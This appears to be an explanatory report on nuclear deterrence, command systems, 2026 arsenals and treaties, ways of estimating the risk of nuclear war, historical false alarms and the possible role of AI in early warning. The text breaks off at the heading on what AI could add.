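# Nuclear Risk, Artificial Intelligence and Whether New Technology Could Reduce Conflict Between Great Powers

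## Nuclear deterrence, command systems and the arsenals of 2026

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. It has shaped relations between the great powers since 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb and ended the American monopoly. Nine states now have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. No state has used one in war since August 1945. Each depends on sensors, communication links and a small number of people to detect an attack and to carry an order to respond. Several have recently begun to add artificial intelligence (AI) to these systems and to their conventional forces.

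### Deterrence and stability

A nuclear attack makes no sense if enough of the victim's weapons would survive to destroy the attacker's cities. The ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack is called a second-strike capability. When two rivals both have one, they live under what strategists call mutually assured destruction. A rival could escape that condition with a disarming first strike, which would destroy the enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy could fire them.

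Such a strike has to be nearly perfect. If an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each of a state's 200 missiles, ten will survive on average. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump told Fox News in November 2026, "You only need about ten". American war planners have always wanted far more than ten, but this arithmetic explains why states spend so much on making even a fraction of their forces hard to find or destroy. They put missiles on submarines, on trucks that move around, and in reinforced concrete silos.

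Strategic stability is the condition in which nuclear rivals feel no pressure to strike first in a crisis or to race for more weapons. One part of it, crisis stability, is high when both governments believe they can safely wait, and low when each fears it could lose its forces by waiting, because then even a government that would prefer peace has a reason to fire. The other part, arms race stability, holds between crises as long as neither side's new weapons threaten the other's ability to retaliate. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* gives a pre-nuclear example of arms race instability, the British battleship *Dreadnought*, which set off a naval race with Germany that lasted until the First World War.

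Measures that help with one problem often worsen another. A state that doubts its second strike can build more weapons, but its rival will probably do the same. It can hide its weapons better, which takes money and years. Or it can prepare to launch under attack, which means firing its missiles after warning of an incoming strike but before the strike lands. This last option is cheap for a state that already has missiles on alert and good sensors, but it makes the state rely heavily on its warning system, because a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

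### From warning to launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the sensors, networks, people and procedures a state uses to detect an attack and order the use of nuclear weapons. The American system is the best documented, and it shows how little time launch under attack allows.

Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's exhaust within about a minute of ignition. A land-based intercontinental missile from Russia needs about 30 minutes to reach the United States, while a missile from a submarine near the coast may need only 10 to 15. Officers at the warning centre in Colorado have a few minutes to check that the sensors are working, compare the signals with known tests and space launches, and report how confident they are that the attack is real. Ground radars provide a second kind of evidence, but they can detect a land-based missile's warheads only later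 in the flight, once the warheads have climbed above the radar's horizon.

If the alarm still appears real after this assessment, the Pentagon's command centre opens a conference call with the president, the defence secretary and senior commanders. The head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, describes the attack and presents prepared options for responding. The president alone decides, and nobody on the call can veto the decision. To give an order, the president confirms his identity with a code from a card. The command centre then sends a short encrypted message to the launch crews, who check it against their own codes. Crews in the missile fields can fire within a few minutes of receiving it. A submarine needs perhaps a quarter of an hour to fire, and a bomber needs hours to reach its target.

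Of the 30 minutes, detection and assessment take perhaps five, the call and the briefing several more, and transmission and launch another five. That leaves the president about ten minutes to think. If a submarine-launched missile is aimed at Washington, the same steps take nearly all the available time.

The deadline matters only to a leader who wants to launch before the incoming warheads arrive. The United States keeps about 400 missiles in silos whose positions Russia knows, and a president could lose these by waiting. Submarines at sea can retaliate hours or days later, if an order can still reach them. China has so far stored most of its warheads apart from their launchers, which makes it slower to launch, but that may be changing. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that China may have placed up to 34 warheads with its operational forces, and they note that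 it is developing an early-warning system. They interpret the two together as an effort to strengthen China's second strike. These changes could also enable and tempt China's leaders, like those of the United States and Russia, to decide within minutes whether to launch.

### The arsenals and the treaties

*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a regularly updated tally for the Federation of American Scientists, puts the world's total at about 12,187 warheads at the beginning of 2026. The total peaked at about 70,300 in 1986. All the figures are estimates, and those for the more secretive states are rough.

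| State | Deployed | Military stockpile | Total, with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | up to 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 |

Between 2,100 and 2,200 of the deployed warheads sit on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in its yearly summary, *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). These are the weapons for which the ten-minute decision matters. The world total still falls each year, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they retired long ago. The number available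 for use has started to grow. SIPRI's estimate rose by about 130 in a year, although part of the rise comes from a reassessment of Russian forces.

New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. The United States and Russia signed it in 2010, and it capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, as Drozdenko notes in *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now* (2026). (The table shows more because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, while the analysts count the weapons at its base.) Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, had offered to respect the limits informally for another year. The United States never formally answered, Liang reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (2026), and Trump called for a better treaty. Russia's foreign minister said that Russia would stay within the old limits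 for as long as the United States did. Both countries have spare warheads that they could load onto existing missiles, and Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned senators that Russia could win a race to load them.

The United States complained that New START left out Russia's shorter-range weapons and China's entire arsenal, which is growing faster than any other. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that China has about 620 warheads and describe three new fields of missile silos, new submarines, and a bomber force that has regained a nuclear mission. The Pentagon expects more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Such projections warrant caution, since the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought in 1984 that China might have more than 800 by 1994, yet in 2020 the Pentagon still put the number in the low 200s. Kristensen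 and his co-authors can match even the present estimate to the forces they can see only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos. And 1,000 warheads would be only about a quarter of the American or the Russian stockpile. But China's arsenal is clearly growing, which leaves Washington planning against two large nuclear rivals at once.

On 6 July 2026 a Chinese submarine in the South China Sea fired a missile with a dummy warhead some 7,000 kilometres into the South Pacific, between Kiribati and Tuvalu. China had fired a long-range missile in that direction in 2024, for the first time since 1980. Australia called the 2026 launch destabilizing, and New Zealand complained that it had only hours' notice, according to Liang's *China Tests Submarine-Launched Missile in Pacific* (2026). In August the United States and 40 other countries asked for at least 24 hours' warning of ballistic missile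 tests. *The Maritime Leg of China's Naval Deterrent is Coming of Age*, from the British defence institute RUSI, treats the test as a sign that China's second-strike capability is maturing. By the logic of deterrence, a China that is sure it can retaliate has less reason to fire early in a crisis. Both readings can be right, because a secure submarine force does not settle the neighbours' worries about China's buildup and intentions.

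France is adding warheads too. President Emmanuel Macron announced the increase on 2 March 2026 at the Île Longue submarine base. It is the first increase since 1992, according to CSIS's *Macron's Île-Longue Speech*. He gave no number, and France will no longer publish the size of its arsenal. The new doctrine, "forward deterrence", also allows French nuclear-capable aircraft to deploy temporarily to allied countries, including Germany and Poland. France does not plan to station the weapons themselves abroad, however, according to OSW (2026), a Warsaw research centre.

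These decisions strain the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which most of the world's states promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and the five that already had them promised to work towards disarmament. Its members review it roughly every five years. The 2026 conference, which closed on 22 May, was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) attributes this to quarrels among a handful of states, including Iran and the United States.

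Diplomacy has not stopped altogether. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen for their first three-way summit. Their declaration, which Xinhua printed in *Full text* (2026), repeats the 1985 formula that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on nuclear risks. None of its four short points mentions AI. Reuters noted in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) that the leaders set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. The Moscow newspaper Vedomosti reported in *Ryabkov* (2026) that a day later Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, saw no grounds yet for formal disarmament talks, with or without China. The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes have had a forum for such conversations since 2010, but the Arms Control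 Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) observes that it has produced nothing tangible on arms control. Still, Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the other two must first make deep cuts, and this may turn out to be the most interesting thing about the meeting.

### Kinds of AI, and older automation

"AI" covers several techniques that could affect nuclear weapons and their use in different ways. In pattern recognition, engineers train a program on a large set of examples, such as satellite images with and without a missile truck, until it can sort images it has never seen. Such programs can be used for early warning and to find an enemy's hidden forces. Decision-support software combines reports from many sources into one picture, ranks the threats in it and proposes responses to a commander. Autonomous weapons, once someone has switched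 them on, select and attack targets without further human action. They are mostly conventional, but they can speed up a war between nuclear powers or hit nuclear forces during it. Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to continue a passage by training on vast amounts of text, and further training teaches them to answer questions and carry out tasks. An officer could use one to summarize intelligence or draft options for a president.

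Secrecy makes it hard to know how much AI NC3 systems already contain. Kristensen and Korda are sure that machine learning now plays some part in many of them. They assume that it mainly supports maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring, and that it has no role in targeting, crisis advice or the authority to launch. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to put AI into their command systems to speed up decisions, and that leaders under stress may fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgment or contrary evidence. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Kristensen and Korda describe present use while the Association's paper is mostly about where things are heading.

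Neither depends on a computer that launches missiles by itself. Perry World House (2026), a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, remarks that governments have found that scenario easy to disavow, though they have made no formal commitment to renounce it. A program with no authority to fire can still matter a great deal if it changes what the officers in Colorado believe in the third minute, or which options the president sees in the tenth.

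Computers have long been part of that sequence. In 1958 the US Air Force began operating SAGE, a network of computers that turned radar signals into tracks of approaching aircraft and helped direct interceptors towards them. When warning satellites arrived around 1970, software screened their infrared data for missile launches. Other programs combined reports from different sensors, matched warheads to targets in the war plans and loaded new targets into missiles. Computers on the ground steered some of the first American intercontinental missiles by radio, and later models carried their own guidance computers. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for passing on a launch order if an attack had killed the leadership.

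All these machines followed rules that engineers had written. A machine-learning system derives its own rules from examples, so it can find patterns that no engineer would have thought to specify, but it can also fail in ways nobody anticipated when a case is unlike its examples. There are no real examples of a large nuclear attack for it to learn from, only simulations.

Unless it began with a false alarm outside a crisis, a nuclear war between great powers would most likely grow out of a confrontation. The annual risk from confrontations is roughly the number of serious ones multiplied by the chance that any one of them ends in nuclear use. A technology that halved the number of confrontations but doubled that chance would leave this risk unchanged. Does AI make a crisis or a faulty warning more likely to end in a launch? Could it also reduce the conflicts that bring nuclear powers into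 crisis?

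## How likely nuclear war is, and how anyone estimates it

Experts' estimates of the chance of nuclear war range from about 0.1 percent to more than 2 percent a year. They differ partly because experts disagree and partly because they are estimating different things. One forecaster has in mind a single warhead fired at a battlefield, and another an exchange that kills tens of millions. They also have different causes in mind, and AI would affect some of these causes much more than others.

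### Four routes to nuclear use

In a deliberate attack, a government uses nuclear weapons with an accurate picture of the situation. Bunn (2026), in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, lists reasons why leaders might launch one. They might expect an attack and want to strike first, or want to destroy a rival's weapons before they become dangerous. They might also be losing a conventional war and hope one limited strike would frighten the enemy into stopping.

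In an inadvertent attack, a government wrongly concludes that it is under attack and fires what it believes is a counterattack. The false warnings of 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995 raised this danger. An inadvertent attack differs from inadvertent escalation, in which deliberate acts push a conflict further than anyone intended. An accidental detonation occurs when safeguards fail and a weapon explodes without an order, as might happen in a bomber crash. In unauthorized use, someone with access to a weapon fires it without the leadership's permission.

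*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) uses these definitions of deliberate, inadvertent and accidental detonation. Its definition of an accident is broad enough to include unauthorized use, since no leader ordered it. Bunn lists the two separately, which makes sense because preventing unauthorized use takes coded locks and reliable crews, while preventing accidents takes safer warheads.

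### How a small yearly risk adds up

In *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2015) compares the world's arsenals to a machine with two knobs. One sets its explosive power, and the other sets the probability, p, that it goes off in any given year. The chance of a year without nuclear war is therefore 1 − p. If every year carries the same risk, independently of the others, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one war in that time is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

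| Chance of war each year | Chance of at least one war in 30 years | Chance of no war in 81 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 92% |
| 0.3% | 9% | 78% |
| 1% | 26% | 44% |

The same formula, run backwards, turns a forecast for several decades into a yearly rate, so that forecasts over different periods become comparable.

The formula's weak point is that it assumes every year carries the same risk. The risk in an ordinary year is probably tiny, but a serious crisis can raise it a great deal. Suppose 29 quiet years carry a risk of 0.1 percent each and one crisis year carries 10 percent. The total risk over the 30 years is then 12.6 percent, most of it from the crisis year. The years are also not independent, because a frightening crisis can make governments more careful afterwards or leave them with a grudge and a larger arsenal. The formula is still useful for converting the risk over one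 period into the risk over another, but the result is not a measurement.

### What 81 years of non-use can show

The last column of the table gives the chance of 81 years without nuclear war at three rates of risk, and a run that long would not be surprising at any of them. The chance falls below 5 percent only if the risk is above about 3.6 percent a year. The record therefore counts against very high estimates, but it cannot distinguish a risk of 0.1 percent a year from one of 1 percent, and most of the argument among experts is about risks in that range.

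The record of peace is also subject to survivorship bias. If a war in the 1960s had killed nearly everyone, there would be no historians today to record it, so any historians who exist will see a long peace even if the risk was always high. This objection is strongest for wars that would end civilization. Historians would have survived a war that killed ten million people, so the absence of such a war is evidence of lower risk.

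Analysts try to learn more from the historical record by studying near misses, the most famous of which is the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade while his advisers argued over whether to bomb the sites. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) quotes a history of the crisis by James Blight and David Welch on how these advisers differed. The hawks preferred the option most likely to remove the missiles, even at a small risk of disaster, while the doves preferred the option least likely to end in nuclear war.

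The most dangerous day was 27 October. Soviet air defences in Cuba shot down an American U-2 without an order from Moscow, killing its pilot. Another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace. In the Atlantic, the US Navy dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By one account its captain, out of contact with Moscow and unsure whether war had begun, ordered his crew to ready the torpedo, and a senior officer on board, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Others who have studied it doubt that the captain came close to firing. A shot would have been both unauthorized, since Moscow had not ordered it, and inadvertent, since the captain would have thought he was already at war. The next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles from Cuba. Kennedy promised not to invade the island and secretly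 agreed to take American missiles out of Turkey.

Bunn reports that Kennedy guessed the chance of nuclear war during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis was one in three. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later put it at up to one in a hundred, though the two men had sat in the same meetings and read the same intelligence. Spread evenly over the 81 years since 1945, the risk from the crisis alone comes to 0.5 percent a year by Kennedy's figure and about 0.01 percent by Bundy's. An estimate of the average annual risk since 1945 can therefore vary by a factor of 40 depending on which figure it uses for the crisis.

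Estimates based on near misses also depend on how likely each one was to end in war. If each of ten near misses had a 1 percent chance of ending in war, the chance that at least one would have done so was about 10 percent; if each had a 10 percent chance, it was 65 percent. Optimists see the fact that someone caught the error every time as a sign that the safeguards work. Pessimists reply that in several cases it was caught by one officer using his own judgment. Lists of near misses are also skewed toward American incidents, because the United States has opened far more of its files than Russia or China has.

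### Multiplying the steps from crisis to war

Another method breaks the path to nuclear war into steps, estimates the chance of each step given the one before, and multiplies. Its attraction is that people may be better at judging one step than a whole war. The Carnegie Endowment tried it in three workshops in 2024, on North Korea, Russia and China, with 36 participants who included nuclear specialists, country experts and skilled forecasters. Each workshop considered four imaginary crises of 2029, in each of which 25 people had already died. Participants estimated how likely the crisis was to climb five steps:

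1. another 100 people die;
2. the adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert;
3. the adversary uses a nuclear weapon in the region;
4. the United States uses one;
5. the adversary strikes an American state.

They could also give a probability to skipping steps.

If each of the five steps has a 10 percent chance, the chance of all five happening is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000. If each has a 1 percent chance, it is one in ten billion. A tenfold disagreement about each step becomes a hundred-thousandfold disagreement about the result. The participants' actual estimates differed far more, by twenty orders of magnitude for the chance of all-out nuclear war in one of the China crises. If that crisis happened once every second, such a war would follow after about 11 seconds by one participant's numbers, and after more than 2,000 times the present age of the universe by another's.

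Some of this disagreement means little, since a chance of one in ten billion and a chance of one in a quadrillion both amount to "never". But participants also disagreed about how a war would come about. Each tended to assign 70 to 75 percent of the risk to a single path, but for every crisis the group named at least five different paths as the most likely. Specialists and forecasters did not differ consistently. The Carnegie Endowment could not say with statistical confidence whether a crisis with North Korea was more dangerous than one with Russia or China.

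The method is better suited to comparing remedies. If every path to war includes a certain step, halving the chance of that step halves the chance of war, whatever the other numbers are. Mathematically, the late steps offered the largest gains, but participants struggled to think of practical ways to stop a nuclear war that had already begun. An early alert of nuclear forces looked like a more promising point to intervene. Participants estimated a 40 to 45 percent chance that, if the adversary went on alert, fewer than 100 people would have died by then. Diplomacy could still matter at that stage, and analysts can study past alerts. It is also easier to judge which steps a new AI system would make more or less likely than to estimate the total risk.

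### Asking experts and forecasters

The most thorough survey is by Williams and colleagues, for the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. They recruited 110 experts with at least five years' work on nuclear policy, or at least two years and a relevant graduate degree. They also recruited 41 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments on world events, and gave a shorter version of the survey to 401 members of the public. The experts and superforecasters spent a median of nine hours on two questionnaires between March and August 2024.

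The main question was how likely "one or more incidents involving nuclear weapons" were to kill more than 10 million people within five years, by 2045. That year is a century after Hiroshima, and the threshold excludes a single strike on a battlefield or a small city. The median expert answered 5 percent, the median superforecaster 1 percent and the median member of the public 10 percent. These are roughly 0.25, 0.05 and 0.5 percent a year.

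Estimates varied widely around both medians. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 1 to 18.5 percent, and the middle half of the superforecasters' from 0.15 to 2.3 percent. Participants with high estimates cited wars and tensions involving nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons, new military technology and the decay of arms control. Those with low estimates cited the long period without nuclear weapons being used and the fear of retaliation, and some thought that only an extensive attack on cities could kill so many people.

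It is hard to say which group deserves more trust. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolved within one to six months, and nobody has shown that their skill extends to forecasts twenty years ahead. The experts know more, but people who expect a nuclear war may be more likely to make a career of preventing one. Williams and colleagues also asked everyone to guess the experts' median forecast. The third of experts whose guesses were least accurate had a median forecast of 25 percent, compared with 2 percent for the most accurate third. Some of the alarmed experts evidently did not realize how unusual their view was, though that does not make them wrong. Few participants came from Russia or East Asia, where they were most needed.

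Earlier surveys produced higher numbers, partly because their questions were broader. In 1997 eleven experts gave a median chance of 29 percent that somebody would use nuclear weapons in combat by 2047, or 0.68 percent a year. In 2005 a panel of 79 put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 20 percent, or 2.2 percent a year. No attack occurred, but that was the more likely outcome even if the estimate was right. In 2022 twelve experts put the chance of a disaster that would kill at least a tenth of humanity at about 0.1 percent a year.

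Participants in the 2024 survey agreed more about what would raise or lower the risk. The median expert said that a conflict between Russia and the United States with at least 500 military deaths would triple the risk, and that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would more than double it. Participants also judged how six general policies would affect the risk, counting only what each policy would cause, not what its adoption would reveal about relations between states.

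| Policy | Reduction in risk: experts | Reduction in risk: superforecasters | Chance of adoption: experts | Chance of adoption: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis communications network joining all nuclear-armed states | 25% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Reviews by every nuclear-armed state of how its weapons could be used by mistake | 20% | 10% | 15% | 7% |
| Joint assessment of AI in NC3 and a moratorium on high-risk uses | 20% | 7% | 20% | 9% |
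| Ratification of the nuclear test ban by all nuclear-armed states | 10% | 5% | 6.5% | 5% |
| End of the US president's sole authority to order nuclear use | 10% | 3% | 10% | 4% |
| Treaty against producing more material for bombs | 9% | 3% | 5% | 5% |

The median expert thought all six measures together would halve the risk, while the median superforecaster thought they would cut it by 42 percent. The communications network came first in both groups, and many participants cited the Cuban missile crisis as the reason. Critics replied that some states don't answer the hotlines they already have.

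### Forecasts in a crisis, and in 2026

In autumn 2022, during Russia's war in Ukraine, American intelligence estimated a 50 percent chance that Putin would order a tactical nuclear strike if Ukraine surrounded Russian troops in Kherson. This is according to the journalist Bob Woodward, whose account the Carnegie Endowment cites. The Biden administration responded with a diplomatic campaign to warn Russia against a strike. Russia withdrew its troops from the city that November before they were surrounded, so nobody can say whether the estimate was accurate.

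*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) collects public forecasts from autumn 2022. In early October, the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a Russian nuclear detonation in Ukraine within a year at 16 percent, and the chance of a nuclear war spreading beyond Ukraine in that time at 1.6 percent. In mid-November, another group, Good Judgment, put the chance of a Russian detonation in Ukraine at 5 percent. The physicist Max Tegmark put the chance of an imminent global nuclear war at 17 percent.

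Many expert warnings in 2026 have not estimated the probability of nuclear war. AFP's *World facing increased nuclear risk, researchers warn* quotes SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, as saying in June that nuclear risks are rising. *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100* (Benton, 2026) reports that in October a commission of 37 experts writing in The Lancet put nuclear war and the malicious use of AI at the top of 17 threats to human health up to 2100.

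Prediction sites publish estimates for any hostile nuclear detonation, which is far more likely than ten million deaths. On Metaculus, *Will a nuclear weapon be detonated as an act of war by 2050?* (tetraspace, 2020) had drawn forecasts from 502 people by November 2025 and stood at 25 percent, or about 1.2 percent a year. But in August 2025 a smaller group answering Metaculus' *How many nuclear weapons will be detonated offensively by 2050?* (2021) put the chance of at least one at about 54 percent. The two questions cover nearly the same event, so such a large gap probably reflects who answered and how the site collected the answers. Manifold's *Nuclear weapon used offensively in 2026*, a small play-money market, stood at 2 percent in May. Such markets are poor at distinguishing 2 percent from 0.2 percent, because a trader who corrects the price has little to gain.

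The best-known indicator is the Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists set to 85 seconds before midnight in January 2026, the closest ever. The Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) explains that the setting reflects a board's overall judgment of nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and AI. The setting is not a probability, because it does not refer to a defined event or period. No rule converts seconds into percentages, and no outcome could show that 85 seconds was too many or too few. The Bulletin's answers to readers, reprinted by Transcend, describe the Clock as "not a forecasting tool". Popular Science's *What the heck is the Doomsday Clock* points out that the Clock did not move during the Cuban missile crisis. In 1963 the Bulletin moved it back from seven minutes to twelve.

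### Whether any forecast isolates the effect of AI

None of these forecasts estimates the chance of nuclear war both with and without AI. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that present systems add to the danger by flooding leaders with information, reinforcing their blind spots and speeding up escalation. It is plausible that AI raises the risk, but the size of the effect is still unknown.

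Other forecasts concern AI but do not measure its effect on war. In *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2022), Wehsener, Walker and colleagues asked professional forecasters whether the United States and China would build neural networks into their nuclear command, control and communications systems by 2028. The median estimates were 20 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China. These were low because the question also required public evidence by 2038. One forecaster thought American adoption 60 percent likely but gave only a 35 percent chance that the public would learn of it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites experts who put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050. Such a catastrophe need not involve nuclear weapons.

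The survey by Williams and colleagues comes closest to an answer. In it, experts and superforecasters estimated the effect of a policy under which the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain would jointly work out how to assess the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) and would suspend the high-risk uses. The median expert expected this to reduce the chance of a catastrophe by a fifth, and the median superforecaster by 7 percent. No participant whose answer was included in the analysis expected the policy to increase the risk, and 22 percent of the experts expected no effect.

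AI may account for more or less than a fifth of the danger. The policy leaves out India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, and it does not cover AI in conventional weapons or in the search for hidden missiles. It might also fail to remove all the harm it targets. The forecast for a moratorium on high-risk uses also doesn't measure how much good the remaining uses might do, for instance by catching a false alarm. The answers date from the summer of 2024, when AI systems were far weaker than they are now. AI could also affect the risk indirectly if better sensors and software made missile submarines easier to detect, but the survey's median participant would not change their forecast of catastrophe in that case.

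## False alarms and the use of AI in early warning

A warning system can report an attack that is not happening or miss one that is. A false alarm might lead a government to start a nuclear war by mistake. If the system misses an attack, the government might lose the missiles and leaders it was counting on to retaliate. Engineers can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. For example, missile exhaust appears as a bright spot in a satellite's infrared image, but fires and sunlit clouds can look bright too. Someone has to decide how closely a spot must resemble exhaust before the alarm sounds. A lower threshold makes the system less likely to miss a missile but more likely to mistake a cloud for one.

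*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a US Senate investigation (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), called this balance "a continuing problem". The United States handled it by keeping the sensors sensitive and having people assess the results. Between January 1979 and June 1980, duty officers held 3,703 routine conferences about odd readings or changes to the sensors, and another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. Four times they escalated to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders. They never reached the last stage, which brings in the president.

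Better information can reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. Satellites detect a missile's heat, while ground radars detect the missile itself, so something that causes a false alarm in a satellite will seldom cause one in a radar too. If each gives a false alarm in one of every 10,000 periods, and their errors are unrelated, both will do so together in one of every 100 million. But waiting for the radar data takes several minutes.

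### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian warning centre in Colorado, showed a full-scale Soviet attack. Software that simulated such an attack to test the computers had somehow fed into the live display. Investigators could never reproduce the fault, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) explains that the alarm was convincing because it followed a realistic script, with the signature of a strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president. Missile crews went to their highest alert. The error became clear about six minutes later, when satellite data did not confirm any attack, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close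 Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015).

On 3 June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip caused a false alarm. NORAD tested its lines to other command posts by constantly sending them messages that showed zero missiles, and the chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. The bomber command's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, then more 18 seconds later, and bomber crews started their engines. Hart and Goldwater found that officers at all the command posts recognized the error within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no plausible pattern, and different posts were receiving different numbers. Even so, an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat. The false alarm recurred three days later, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault. GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, later put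 the cost of repairing the chip and the test procedures at more than $16 million.

One of these alarms woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning. His military assistant first reported 250 missiles, then 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute from calling Carter when the assistant called again to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979 and Kimball (2019) to June 1980. June seems more likely, since that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington.

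The Soviet false alarm came on 26 September 1983, when a new satellite system called Oko reported one American missile and then four more. Relations with the United States were already very bad. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and a secret American review later concluded that Washington may have unintentionally put relations "on a hair trigger" that year, according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015). The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction. He thought the United States was unlikely to start a war with only five missiles, he did not trust the new system, and the ground radars showed nothing. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had probably fooled the satellites. Petrov could not launch missiles himself, and his superiors might have shared his doubts, so the claim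 that he alone prevented a war is too strong. But if he had confidently reported an attack, his report would have gone to leaders who already feared one.

On 25 January 1995 a Russian radar picked up a rocket rising from Norway. It was carrying instruments to study the northern lights, but on radar it resembled a missile from an American submarine. President Boris Yeltsin activated the briefcase he could use to authorize a nuclear launch. Within minutes the radar track showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Norway had announced the launch weeks before, but nobody had told the radar crew.

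### Why a crisis changes what an alarm means

The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarizes, argues that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have ended worse if there had been serious tension with Moscow, or if Soviet missile tests had happened to coincide with them. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once its effect has appeared, shows how much the setting matters. If p is the chance of an attack before the alarm sounds, d the chance that the system detects a real attack, and f the chance of a false alarm when there is none, then the chance that an alarm is real is

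dp / (dp + f(1 − p)).

Suppose an early-warning system judges once an hour whether an attack is under way. It detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm in one of every 10,000 quiet hours, or roughly once a year. In calm times the chance of an attack in a given hour might be one in a million, or a little under 1 percent a year. Over 100 million such hours, the system would detect 99 of 100 attacks and give about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1 percent of its alarms would be real.

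If a crisis raised the chance of an attack in a given hour to 1 percent, a million such hours would contain 10,000 attacks. The same system would detect 9,900 of them and raise 99 false alarms, so about 99 percent of its alarms would be real.

| Chance of attack before the alarm | Chance the alarm is real, with 1 false alarm in 10,000 hours | Chance the alarm is real, with 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
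| 1 in a million | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 99.9% |

It is therefore not necessarily irrational for a leader to believe an alarm in a crisis. But p is a guess. Kennedy's and Bundy's estimates for the Cuban missile crisis differed more than thirtyfold. If a leader puts the chance of attack at 1 in 100 when it is really 1 in 100,000, the alarm will seem 99 percent likely to be real when the true chance is only 9 percent, and the leader will have no way to discover the mistake in the next ten minutes.

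A crisis can also raise f, because both sides move forces and hold exercises, which creates more activity that can be mistaken for an attack. One side's precautions can also alarm the other. After the 1980 incidents, reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers who saw American bombers preparing for take-off might raise their own alert and set off a chain reaction. An official replied that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

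### What AI could add

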